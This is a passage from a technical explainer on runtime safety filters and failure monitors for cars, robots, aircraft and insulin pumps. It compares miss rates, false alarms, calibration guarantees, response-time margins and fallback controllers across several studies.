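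The team then trained a world model on recordings in which the car only went straight or turned left. The resulting filter classified states as unsafe if the car needed a right turn to escape. This error follows from the recursion, which takes a maximum over the machine's own actions. If the training data leave out one of those actions, the value can only fall or stay the same, so the filter may raise false alarms. Leaving out a disturbance has the opposite effect, because the recursion takes a minimum over disturbances. The value can then only rise or stay the same, so the filter may miss failures.

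In a test in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), a simulated car entered a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as it ever had in training. Several existing filters, including one by Nakamura and colleagues, made the more dangerous error of intervening too late, and the car hit an obstacle. One of these filters was meant to detect unfamiliar states by checking whether several networks disagreed, but the networks all made similar wrong predictions.

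Nakamura and colleagues used their filter on a real robot arm to correct a controller that had learned to lift an open bag of sweets by the wrong end. Spills fell from 11 in 15 attempts to four, and three of those four involved a single sweet. The filter, trained on one brand of sweets, also prevented a spill with bags of the same brand in other colours. It failed with two bags of another brand, which were stiffer and had different contents. The world model probably recognised the new bags well enough but predicted their movement badly.

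### Scoring an action and what usually follows

The value function assumes that the machine will act as well as possible from the next step on. This is reasonable if a filter can take over, but a robot left to its ordinary controller may do much worse. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, instead score what happens if the robot takes an action and then carries on as usual:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = min{ *h*(*s*, *a*), γ × *Q*(*s*′, π(*s*′)) }

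Here *s*′ is the next state, π(*s*′) is the action the robot's controller would choose there, and γ is 0.99, so later steps count slightly less. The current score *h* combines how well the camera sees the object, how familiar the scene is and how well the gripper is placed. A small network changes the weights of these three measures during the task, since the gripper blocks the view as it closes. With equal weights, TAIL-Safe would have classified all 152 successful runs in one data set as unsafe.

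To train it, Ahmed and Begum ran the controller about 500 times per task in a realistic visual copy of the workspace, moving objects by up to 5 cm or turning them by up to 30 degrees. About 40% of the runs failed. In use, if *Q* is negative, the program changes the action in up to ten small steps, each in the direction that raises *Q* fastest, and stops once *Q* is no longer negative.

On two real-robot tasks, success rose from 20–25% to 100%, with 50 runs per task and condition. The paper also compares TAIL-Safe with three simpler monitors on 480 recorded runs.

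| Monitor | AUROC for each moment | Corrected actions that pass TAIL-Safe's own test |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among five controllers | 0.525 | 0% |
| Classifier trained on safe and unsafe moments | 0.987 | 7% |
| Current score *h* alone | 0.999 | Not applicable |
| TAIL-Safe | 0.999 | 100% |

The disagreement monitor did little better than guessing, because the controllers tended to choose the same wrong action. The classifier recognised unsafe moments well, but its score was almost flat around them, so testing small changes to the action did not show which direction was safer. The last column is biased towards TAIL-Safe, because it uses TAIL-Safe's own kind of score to determine whether a correction counts.

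The current score alone matched TAIL-Safe on ordinary moments. TAIL-Safe did better on what Ahmed and Begum call "deceptive" states, where the current score is good but the run later fails. It put the average scores of safe and deceptive states 0.93 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.29 for the current score. If the scores are normally distributed, those gaps correspond to AUROCs of about 0.74 and 0.58. TAIL-Safe therefore improves prediction in safe-looking states, but its estimated AUROC there is far below the 0.999 in the table.

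The near-perfect results also call for some caution. The network that sets the weights seems to have been tested on the same 270 runs used to train it. Ahmed and Begum give the average lead time as 410 milliseconds in one place and 23 milliseconds in another, and some of their success rates don't correspond to a whole number of runs. They report that the scores become unreliable when objects move further than they did in training.

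### How many safe actions a filter refuses

A filter that rejected every action would never miss a dangerous one. A fair comparison therefore requires setting filters to the same miss rate and counting the safe actions they reject. Mootz and colleagues did this in November 2026 with the simulated ball and maze described earlier. They counted an action as unsafe if the ball would hit a wall or the block during the push or while braking afterwards.

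Mootz and colleagues first measured how well each latent state separates safe actions from unsafe ones. They grouped similar combinations of latent state and action into cells, then calculated the overlap, which is the share of safe actions that are in a cell with at least one unsafe action. For example, if 600 of 1,000 safe actions share a cell with one unsafe action and the other 400 are in cells with none, the overlap is 60%. A filter that treats every action in a cell the same way must reject all 600 to catch the unsafe one. They proved that no such filter can reject fewer safe actions without missing an unsafe action in the data.

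The overlap was 96–97% for an ordinary world model, 94–96% for one also trained on safety labels, and 44–46% for a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The filters actually tested used a small classifier that can distinguish actions within a cell, so they refused fewer safe actions. The table shows the share they refused.

| What the classifier receives | 0.2% of unsafe actions missed | 2% missed | 5% missed | 20% missed |
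|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's position and speed only | 84% | 56% | 37% | 8% |
| Ordinary world model's latent state | 67% | 30% | 20% | 4% |
| Latent state also trained on safety labels | 64% | 32% | 20% | 4% |
| Separate safety encoder's latent state | 28% | 16% | 11% | 4% |
| True state, including the block's position | 60% | 26% | 16% | 5% |

The miss rates here are the team's targets. The representation hardly matters if a filter is allowed to miss one unsafe action in five, but it matters a great deal at low miss rates. Stricter limits also lead to more refusals. Even with the best encoder, lowering the target from 2% to 0.2% nearly doubled them.

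The last row is surprising because the classifier given the true state refused more safe actions than the one using the separate encoder. Missing information can't explain that. The separate encoder probably presents the relevant facts in a form that is easier for a small classifier to use, so some of the other filters' refusals may come from a weak classifier rather than from information missing in the latent state.

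Refusals also explain why the ball reached its goal less often with the ordinary world model's filter. When the ball had a clear route, it neither collided nor reached the goal in 61% of runs with that filter, compared with 22% for the separate encoder. The team trained each of the two world models only once.

### Whether worst-case reasoning flags nearly everything

If the inputs have no limits, worst-case reasoning shows that almost any situation could end badly. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) considers a car in dense traffic whose predictor assumes that every other driver wants to hit it. The predictor would predict a collision every few seconds. But assuming that everyone follows the rules perfectly understates the risk.

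*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, gives a less extreme example, in which a stopped vehicle might be hidden in front of the car ahead. A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) that can brake at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop, even with no reaction time. Motorway drivers often leave a much smaller gap.

Some of the excess caution comes from ignoring how a car can respond. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) explains that calculating forwards to every place a vehicle could reach ignores how drivers react. Working backwards from collisions accounts for the car's own reactions and flags fewer situations as unsafe, but it still assumes the other driver is trying to collide with it. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) argues that a car needn't plan around every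 position another vehicle could reach, because it can respond to new observations as it gets them. This argument fails if the car's sensors stop working.

The main reply to the objection is to limit the inputs. In the two-car example, the safe gap depends on how hard the front car might brake.

| Hardest braking assumed | Gap required at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 30.0 metres |
| 8 m/s² | 38.3 metres |
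| 10 m/s² | 43.3 metres |
| Instant stop | 63.3 metres |

With a limit of 6 m/s², the calculation only just accepts the 30-metre gap. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car still hits it at 10 m/s, and no alarm sounds beforehand. The limit makes the filter usable, but the filter again misses the crashes it was meant to prevent.

Seo and Bajcsy measured this trade-off with a simulated car much like the one in Nakamura's test. In one version, the car's steering could reverse at random. In the other, disturbances pushed the car along each axis at up to 0.3 m/s while it drove at 1 m/s. A state counted as unsafe if the worst disturbances could cause a collision no matter how well the car steered, and the team could calculate exactly which states were unsafe.

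Their method lets a disturbance change the world model's prediction by a limited amount. They used 1,000 separate runs to set the limit so that every real step should fall within it in about 99% of similar runs. A second check penalises predicted states that look unlike the training data. The table gives the share of unsafe states missed, then the share of safe states flagged.

| How the filter treats uncertain futures | Reversed steering: missed / flagged | Pushes: missed / flagged |
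|---|---|---|
| Average of the predictions | 13% / 1% | 34% / 0% |
| Worst of ten random predictions | 3% / 6% | 2% / 16% |
| Worst case within the fitted limit | 5% / 4% | 7% / 2% |
| Half that limit | 14% / 1% | 27% / 0% |
| Twice that limit | 2% / 13% | 1% / 73% |
| Fitted limit without the second check | 0% / 38% | 0% / 76% |

Worst-case reasoning doesn't have to flag nearly everything, but it can if the limit is only twice as wide as it should be. Averaging, which earlier latent filters used, missed up to a third of the unsafe states. Ten random predictions did quite well with reversed steering, partly because both outcomes were common. They would do much worse with an event as rare as the front car braking hard.

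Too much caution doesn't guarantee safety, because a filter that rates every action as dangerous has little basis for choosing a good replacement. In another simulation, a robot had to slide one block onto another without knowing their friction or weight. With no filter, it succeeded in 44% of runs and failed in 54%. With the filter but not the second check, it never succeeded and still failed in 43%. With both, it succeeded in 73% and failed in 19%.

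### Where to set the limits

Road engineers can take the limits from recorded traffic. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) fits "reasonably foreseeable" maximum values to such data, such as how quickly a pedestrian or car changes direction. Traffic rules are another possible source, but people don't always follow them. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that just over half of drivers in data from the self-driving company Waymo kept strictly to the safe-distance rule. Most of the others broke it only slightly, so a somewhat looser limit would cover most of them.

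*Formal Certification Methods* mentions that a car that has allowed for every lawful action may not be legally responsible for a crash. Its passengers can still be hurt, though. Limits fitted to data have a similar weakness. In the two-car example, hard braking follows only 1% of windows, so a limit that covers 99% of behaviour could leave out the braking that causes every crash. Engineers therefore need to consider how bad the excluded cases are, as well as how rare, when they choose the limit. World models add another difficulty, since Seo and Bajcsy's method can't find a danger that the model never learned to represent.

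Cao and Bansal widen the limit while the machine is running. Their filter compares each prediction with what the camera then shows. If the errors grow, it searches a larger region around the next predicted state and uses the lowest safety value it finds there. When the simulated car entered the slippery patch, the errors rose sharply and the filter steered away in time. In a test with a real robot arm that threw a tomato into a bin, they delayed the camera images by about two-thirds of a second. Their filter prevented twice as many failed throws as the best of the other filters.

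In simulation, the extra caution left more tasks unfinished, partly because the ordinary controller hadn't learned how to continue after an intervention. The program can also respond only to prediction errors that have already occurred. The slippery patch caused several before the obstacle, but a front car that drives steadily until it brakes causes none beforehand.

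## Setting alarms, checking again later and keeping a fallback

If there is no sign of the braking beforehand, no forecast will identify which cars are about to crash. An engineer can still lower the alarm threshold and accept more false alarms. A predictor that keeps checking can also detect the braking once it has begun, and a car with a response ready may then stop in time.

### Setting a threshold from past failures

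The cost rule given earlier sets the threshold from how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. People often disagree about this, so engineers may instead choose a limit on the miss rate, such as 10%, and work out the threshold from recorded failures. Conformal calibration, which Kim and colleagues used for their pouring robot, does this with a mathematical guarantee.

Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, applied it to test flights, in which pilots fly demanding manoeuvres to learn how an aircraft behaves. Their monitor should tell the pilot to break off before the sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g. They built and tested it in simulation, in five steps:

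1. They simulated the manoeuvre with randomly chosen aircraft characteristics until 50 runs had broken the limit. The safe runs produced along the way supplied the safe examples.
2. From each unsafe run they took three consecutive outputs, ending 0.25 seconds before the aircraft broke the limit. Each output has six numbers, including the roll rate, the sideways acceleration and the rudder position.
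3. A simple linear model, fitted to the safe runs, predicted the six numbers 0.25 seconds later.
4. They scored each prediction by its squared distance from the nearest unsafe example minus its squared distance from the nearest safe one. A low score therefore means that the prediction looks unsafe.
5. They scored each of the 50 unsafe examples against the others and ranked the scores from lowest to highest. For a 10% limit, the threshold is the 46th score, and the monitor raises an alarm at or below it.

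The guarantee comes from ranking the scores. If a new unsafe run comes from the same source as the other 50, its score is equally likely to take any of the 51 possible places among theirs. The monitor misses the run only if its score lands in one of the five places above the 46th score, which has a 5 in 51 chance, or 9.8%. This holds even if the score predicts danger poorly, though the monitor then raises many false alarms.

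The pilot can also watch a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the danger. A value of 0.05 means only about one unsafe run in 20 looked this safe a quarter of a second before breaking the limit. This number isn't the probability of failure, which also depends on how many safe runs look the same.

Feldman and colleagues repeated the procedure with ten sets of 50 unsafe runs and tested the monitors on 500 further runs. On average, the miss rate stayed below whatever maximum they chose. The monitor also raised fewer false alarms than three of the four alternatives. The fourth, which raised fewer than the monitor, compared the predicted sideways acceleration with its limit. That comparison works when the limit is a single known number, but some limits, such as those on structural loads, may take too long to calculate in flight.

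A quarter of a second is very little warning for a person. The driver in Shetty and colleagues' example needed at least 0.7 seconds just to react.

The tests also used the same pilot input in every run, one second of rudder in one direction and then one second in the other, so only the aircraft was unknown. Its characteristics are hidden, but they affect its response from the start, so even three recent outputs contain some evidence of them. A sudden push like the one at Munich might leave no such evidence beforehand. Feldman and colleagues suggest that later versions could also forecast the pilot's actions.

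### What an average limit hides

A monitor can meet a 10% limit on missed failures and still miss every failure that starts from a safe-looking state. This happens if such failures make up 10% of the total and the monitor catches all the others.

Conformal calibration makes this outcome likely, because it ranks failures by how dangerous they looked and lets the alarm miss those that looked safest. Suppose a fleet meets the two-car window 10,000 times and crashes in 100 of them. It also meets 3,000 windows with clear signs of danger and crashes in 900 of them. A calibrated predictor gives the first kind a risk of 1% and the second a risk of 30%. The table shows what happens as the limit gets stricter. The program can't rank windows with the same score, so it chooses among them at random.

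| Limit on the overall miss rate | Crashes caught, clear signs | Crashes caught, safe-looking | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 of 900 | 0 of 100 | 2,100 |
| 5% | 900 of 900 | 50 of 100 | 7,050 |
| 1% | 900 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 11,010 |

Tightening the limit from 10% to 5% catches 50 more crashes and adds 4,950 false alarms. The guarantee holds in all three rows, but in the last two the program meets it partly by raising alarms at random.

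The limit also holds only on average over many possible sets of recorded failures. If an engineer sets one threshold from 50 separate failures, as in the fifth step, its true miss rate will be between about 4% and 17% nine times out of ten. A regulator who reads "at most 10%" may not expect that much variation.

### Separate limits for separate groups

An engineer can calibrate a separate threshold for each group of situations, such as stable and unstable approaches. The guarantee then applies within each group, so good results on unstable approaches can't make up for misses on stable ones.

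Each group then needs its own recorded failures. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) uses a version of the method that needs more than 1/δ − 1 recorded failures for a miss limit of δ. Without that many, the program can keep the guarantee only by raising an alarm every time.

In the invented airline described earlier, one landing in 1,000 is hard. Suppose one hard landing in ten follows a normal-looking approach.

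| Limit within the normal-looking group | Failures needed in that group | Landings needed to record them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 100,000 |
| 5% | 20 | 200,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 1,000,000 |

These are bare minimums. With only ten failures, the threshold depends on the single failure that looked safest, so one odd recording can change it a lot. Using several moments from the same failed landing doesn't help much because neighbouring moments resemble each other, so Feldman's team took one example from each run.

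To use a separate threshold for each group, the program must also be able to classify a case before the outcome. It can group landings by how stable the approach is, but it can't group tokamak disruptions by whether a metal flake will cause them, because the flake hasn't fallen yet. For groups that can't be identified in advance, an engineer can only measure the miss rate afterwards.

Even with enough data, a separate limit doesn't make the windows easier to tell apart, so a strict limit still causes alarms in most of the safe-looking ones. The advantage of a separate limit is that the engineer can see this and decide whether to accept that many alarms.

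All these guarantees weaken when conditions change. Sinha's team proved that the miss rate is at most

δ + 1/(*n* + 1) + *TV*

where *n* is the number of recorded failures. *TV*, the total variation distance, measures how much the failures met in use differ from the recorded ones. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets of conditions give to any one event.

Suppose a better controller prevents many of the obvious failures, so the share of failures that start from safe-looking states rises from 10% to 30%. If nothing else about the failures changes, *TV* is 20 percentage points. A monitor that misses all the safe-looking failures and no others would see its miss rate rise from 10% to 30%, which is close to the largest increase the bound allows. Terrosi and colleagues found a similar effect in simulation. After their car learned to drive better, the unchanged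 safety monitor prevented a smaller share of the remaining crashes.

### More warnings but not better timed ones

A warning can also come before any danger is visible. *PaSBench-Video* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 AI models time their warnings when watching video. It used 481 clips that end in an accident and 259 in which nothing goes wrong, covering driving, home life, health care and factories. Annotators marked when the danger first became visible and when the accident began. Every 0.3 seconds, each model received the last three seconds of video and its own notes on the earlier footage, and decided whether to warn.

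A first warning counted as well timed if it came after the danger became visible and at least one second before the accident. Depending on the model, 9% to 31% of the accident clips got a well-timed first warning. The more sensitive models missed fewer accidents, but most of their extra warnings came too early. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave some warning at least a second before 94% of the accidents, but its first warning was well timed in only 31%, and it also identified the right danger in only 20%.

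Early warnings could still help, and some may have been reasonable, because annotators who were unsure when a danger became visible chose the later time. But the sensitive models also warned when nothing was wrong. Claude Opus 4.7 warned in 47% of the safe clips. In safe driving clips, which lasted 36 seconds on average, it gave an average of 39 warnings. A driver would soon ignore its warnings, including any that came before an accident.

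In one comparison, Opus 4.7 warned of accidents less reliably in dashcam clips than in clips from home and security cameras, which fits the idea that failures are harder to predict when they begin in safe-looking states. With home and security cameras, it timed its first warning well in 56% of accidents and warned in 23% of safe clips. With dashcams, it timed its first warning well in 6% of accidents and warned in 82% of safe clips. Zhao and colleagues suggest that dangers at home usually stand out, as open flames do, whereas traffic looks much the same before a collision as on any other day.

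The test was easier than real monitoring in one important respect, because the team removed accidents that seemed predictable only in hindsight, which would include many of those caused by late inputs. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two models that helped select the clips, which may have biased the results in its favour. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones in the test and would probably score higher, but in the clips that the team removed there would still be no visible warning for them to detect.

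### Checking again with a shorter horizon

A predictor can estimate risk over a long horizon to catch dangers that build up slowly, then check again over a shorter horizon for any that the first estimate missed.

Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues (2023), in *KnowSafe*, built such a pair for the same kind of automatic insulin pump as in the earlier insulin study. One network forecasts glucose two hours ahead and the other 30 minutes ahead. The training penalised forecasts in which glucose changed faster than it realistically could. The table compares these networks with similar ones trained without the penalty, on two patient simulators. All rates are per whole 12.5-hour simulation.

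| Simulator and training | Two hours: missed | Two hours: false alarms | 30 minutes: missed | 30 minutes: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucosym, with penalty | 1.4% | 6.1% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Glucosym, without penalty | 3.7% | 9.1% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| UVA-Padova, with penalty | 1.5% | 3.9% | 0% | 1.2% |
| UVA-Padova, without penalty | 21.3% | 9.1% | 4.5% | 8.2% |

The shorter forecast was more accurate in every row. The system runs it first and runs the two-hour forecast only if the short one finds no danger. An alarm from either counts, so the pair has the low miss rate of the short forecast but also most of the false alarms of the long one. In a later test, the full system stepped in during 5.4% of 11,095 harmless simulations.

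The long forecast is still useful because it leaves time for a gentle correction. If only the short forecast predicts danger, the program lets glucose change faster so the patient returns to safety in time. The system kept glucose within the safe range in 92.8% of the 6,545 simulations that would otherwise have become dangerous. When the team kept the forecasts but replaced the planned correction with a single network that chose each dose, the figure fell to 88.5%.

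A different system, which compared the pump's commands with those of a trained network, gave the earliest alarms and had the longest time to react because it raised alarms throughout the simulations. It also stepped in during 97% of the harmless simulations and made 21% of them dangerous.

The zero miss rates call for caution because the simulated patients ate no further meals and took no exercise, as if they were asleep after dinner. A snack or a run after the forecast could make a two-hour forecast wrong, and these results don't show how the pair would handle one. The only unexpected events were faults in the pump's controller. In the earlier insulin study, the danger came about three hours after the fault on average, which gives a predictor that checks every five minutes many chances to notice the fault.

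### The time left after a decisive input

A late check can still prevent the two cars from crashing if the total delay before the rear car starts braking is under about 1.08 seconds.

The total delay has several parts:

- the time until the sensors show the braking
- the wait until the next check
- the computing time
- the time that a driver or a machine takes to respond

An automatic system that needs half a second for all of this stops with 11.7 metres to spare. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react crashes even if a perfect alarm sounds the instant the front car brakes. Checking ten times as often wouldn't save that driver, because the reaction alone takes too long.

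The same calculation works for other machines. An engineer estimates how long after the decisive input a response can still prevent the failure, then compares that time with the total delay. That time is shorter than the time until the failure, because the response needs time to take effect.

Perodou, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Critical-time metric for risk analysis against sharp input anomalies*, calculate a closely related quantity called "critical time", which is how long a machine is sure to stay within its safe limits after a sudden abnormal input, such as a failed pump or a hacked control signal. Their program checks whether the machine must still be safe after one time step, then two, and so on, whatever the abnormal input does within its physical limits. It stops at the first step where it can't prove this, so its estimate is cautious.

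The example is a set of four linked water tanks with two pumps. Valves divide each pump's flow between an upper and a lower tank, and the water levels must stay within set limits. The table gives the critical time for three valve settings.

| Share of flow to the lower tanks (pump 1, pump 2) | Pumps cut out | Pumps stuck at full power | Worst possible input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75%, 55% | 7 seconds | 4 seconds | 4 seconds |
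| 70%, 55% | 14 seconds | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |
| 70%, 60% | 12 seconds | 12 seconds | 12 seconds |

The third setting gives operators three times as long as the first, even though prediction is no better. The second setting is the best of those tested if the pumps cut out, but it leaves only six seconds if they stick at full power. Perodou and colleagues therefore recommend considering the critical time when choosing the design, instead of relying entirely on faster detection.

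A person who has to take over often has too little time. Sharifi and colleagues set their prediction horizon to three seconds because they considered that the minimum time a person needs to take control of a vehicle travelling at 30 mph (48 km/h). In the driving clips of *PaSBench-Video*, the median time from the first visible danger to the accident was 2.2 seconds. Even with an instant warning, a person who needed three seconds would be too late in more than half of those clips. Someone already driving could react faster.

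The video models would also be too slow. The fastest took a median of 3.5 seconds to answer, so in most driving clips its warning would arrive after the collision. Zhao and colleagues left computing time out of the scores to measure how well the models judge danger.

### Keeping a fallback ready

A quick check helps only if the machine has a safe response available at that moment, and often it doesn't. For example, a drone whose camera fails can't safely land at once if it is above a busy road.

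Fallback-safe control, the method that Sinha's team developed, keeps such a response available at every step. It relies on a recovery set, meaning a group of states in which the machine can stay safe without the part that failed. A drone that has landed in a field is in a recovery set because it no longer needs a camera to avoid obstacles. The controller works like this:

1. At each step it makes two plans, one for the normal task and one that ends in a recovery set. The second must work for any wind and any sensor error within stated limits, and it may use only the sensors that should survive the failure.
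2. Both plans begin with the same action, and the controller carries out that action.
3. If there is no alarm at the next step, it makes two new plans.
4. If there is an alarm, it follows the rest of the last fallback plan and then stays in the recovery set.

The normal plan and the fallback plan start with the same action, so the machine can take that action and still have the fallback available. The team proved that this keeps the machine safe as long as the monitor raises an alarm no later than the first step at which a sensor error exceeds its limit.

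In a simulation, a drone had to cross a road without landing on it. One controller slowed the drone until it had found a plan that could end on the far side, and only then crossed. A second controller planned a landing only after the camera had failed, and its drone came down on the road. The drone had a perfect failure detector in these tests, so they show the value of preparing a plan in advance but not how well a real monitor would perform.

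Sinha and colleagues tested a monitor on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network estimated the aircraft's position from camera images, but its 40,000 training images all showed clear mornings. Rain or snow could start partway through a test. The fallback was to brake to a stop. The monitor measured how unfamiliar each image looked. The team set its threshold from 100 recorded runs, using one moment from each run in which the position estimate failed.

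They then did 900 test runs. With a 10% limit on missed failures, no aircraft left the runway. In over 80% of the runs in which the aircraft stopped, it would have gone off the runway without the fallback. The other stops were false alarms in the sense used here, because no failure would have followed. The team instead counted a stop as a false alarm only if the error in the estimated position was never excessive, and found almost none.

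A predictor running in clear weather would have had no evidence that rain was coming. The image changed as soon as the rain started, while the aircraft still had room to stop, so the monitor didn't need to predict the rain.

### When a late check is better than an early warning

A late check is often better when dangerous and safe cases look the same in the early data. An early alarm could prevent all 100 crashes in the 10,000 two-car windows only if the rear car responded in every window. A check that waits for the front car to brake hard requires a harsher response, but only in the 100 windows where it is needed.

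This only works if the sensors show the decisive input and the total delay is shorter than the time left. The response also has to be safe at short notice. An emergency stop would be the wrong fallback for the warehouse robots, because hard braking makes many of them drop their crates. Checking each order in advance or driving more slowly would work better.

An early warning is better when the response is slow but causes little disruption, or when the danger shows well in advance. For an airliner crew, a warning at 300 feet that the approach is unstable is much more useful than one during the flare.

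Keeping a fallback available restricts how a system operates even when nothing goes wrong. The drone had to slow down before the road, and a car has to keep a longer gap. Sinha's method also cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, so each false alarm ends the task.

### When no time remains

Some decisive inputs leave no time to respond. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² while the rear car can manage only 6 m/s². If the gap is less than 8.3 metres, they will collide even if both start braking at the same instant. A predictor that waits for the front car to brake can't prevent this, however fast it is. The table shows the gap needed at this speed for different delays.

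| Total delay before the rear car brakes | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| None | 8.3 metres |
| 0.5 seconds, an automatic system | 18.3 metres |
| 1.5 seconds, the driver in the example | 38.3 metres |
| 3 seconds, a person taking over | 68.3 metres |

Each tenth of a second cut from the response time shortens the necessary gap by two metres. A faster response therefore allows a smaller gap, but only down to 8.3 metres. Below that, the rear car needs more distance, a lower speed or better brakes before the front car starts braking.

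The same applies to a tokamak when a disruption follows a metal flake faster than the protective system can respond, and to a pilot who pushes the stick forward in the last second before touchdown. The engines can't respond in that time, and the other pilot can barely speak. By then, the main protection left is a margin that the designers added years earlier, such as landing gear that can withstand a harder landing than any the crew expects to make.
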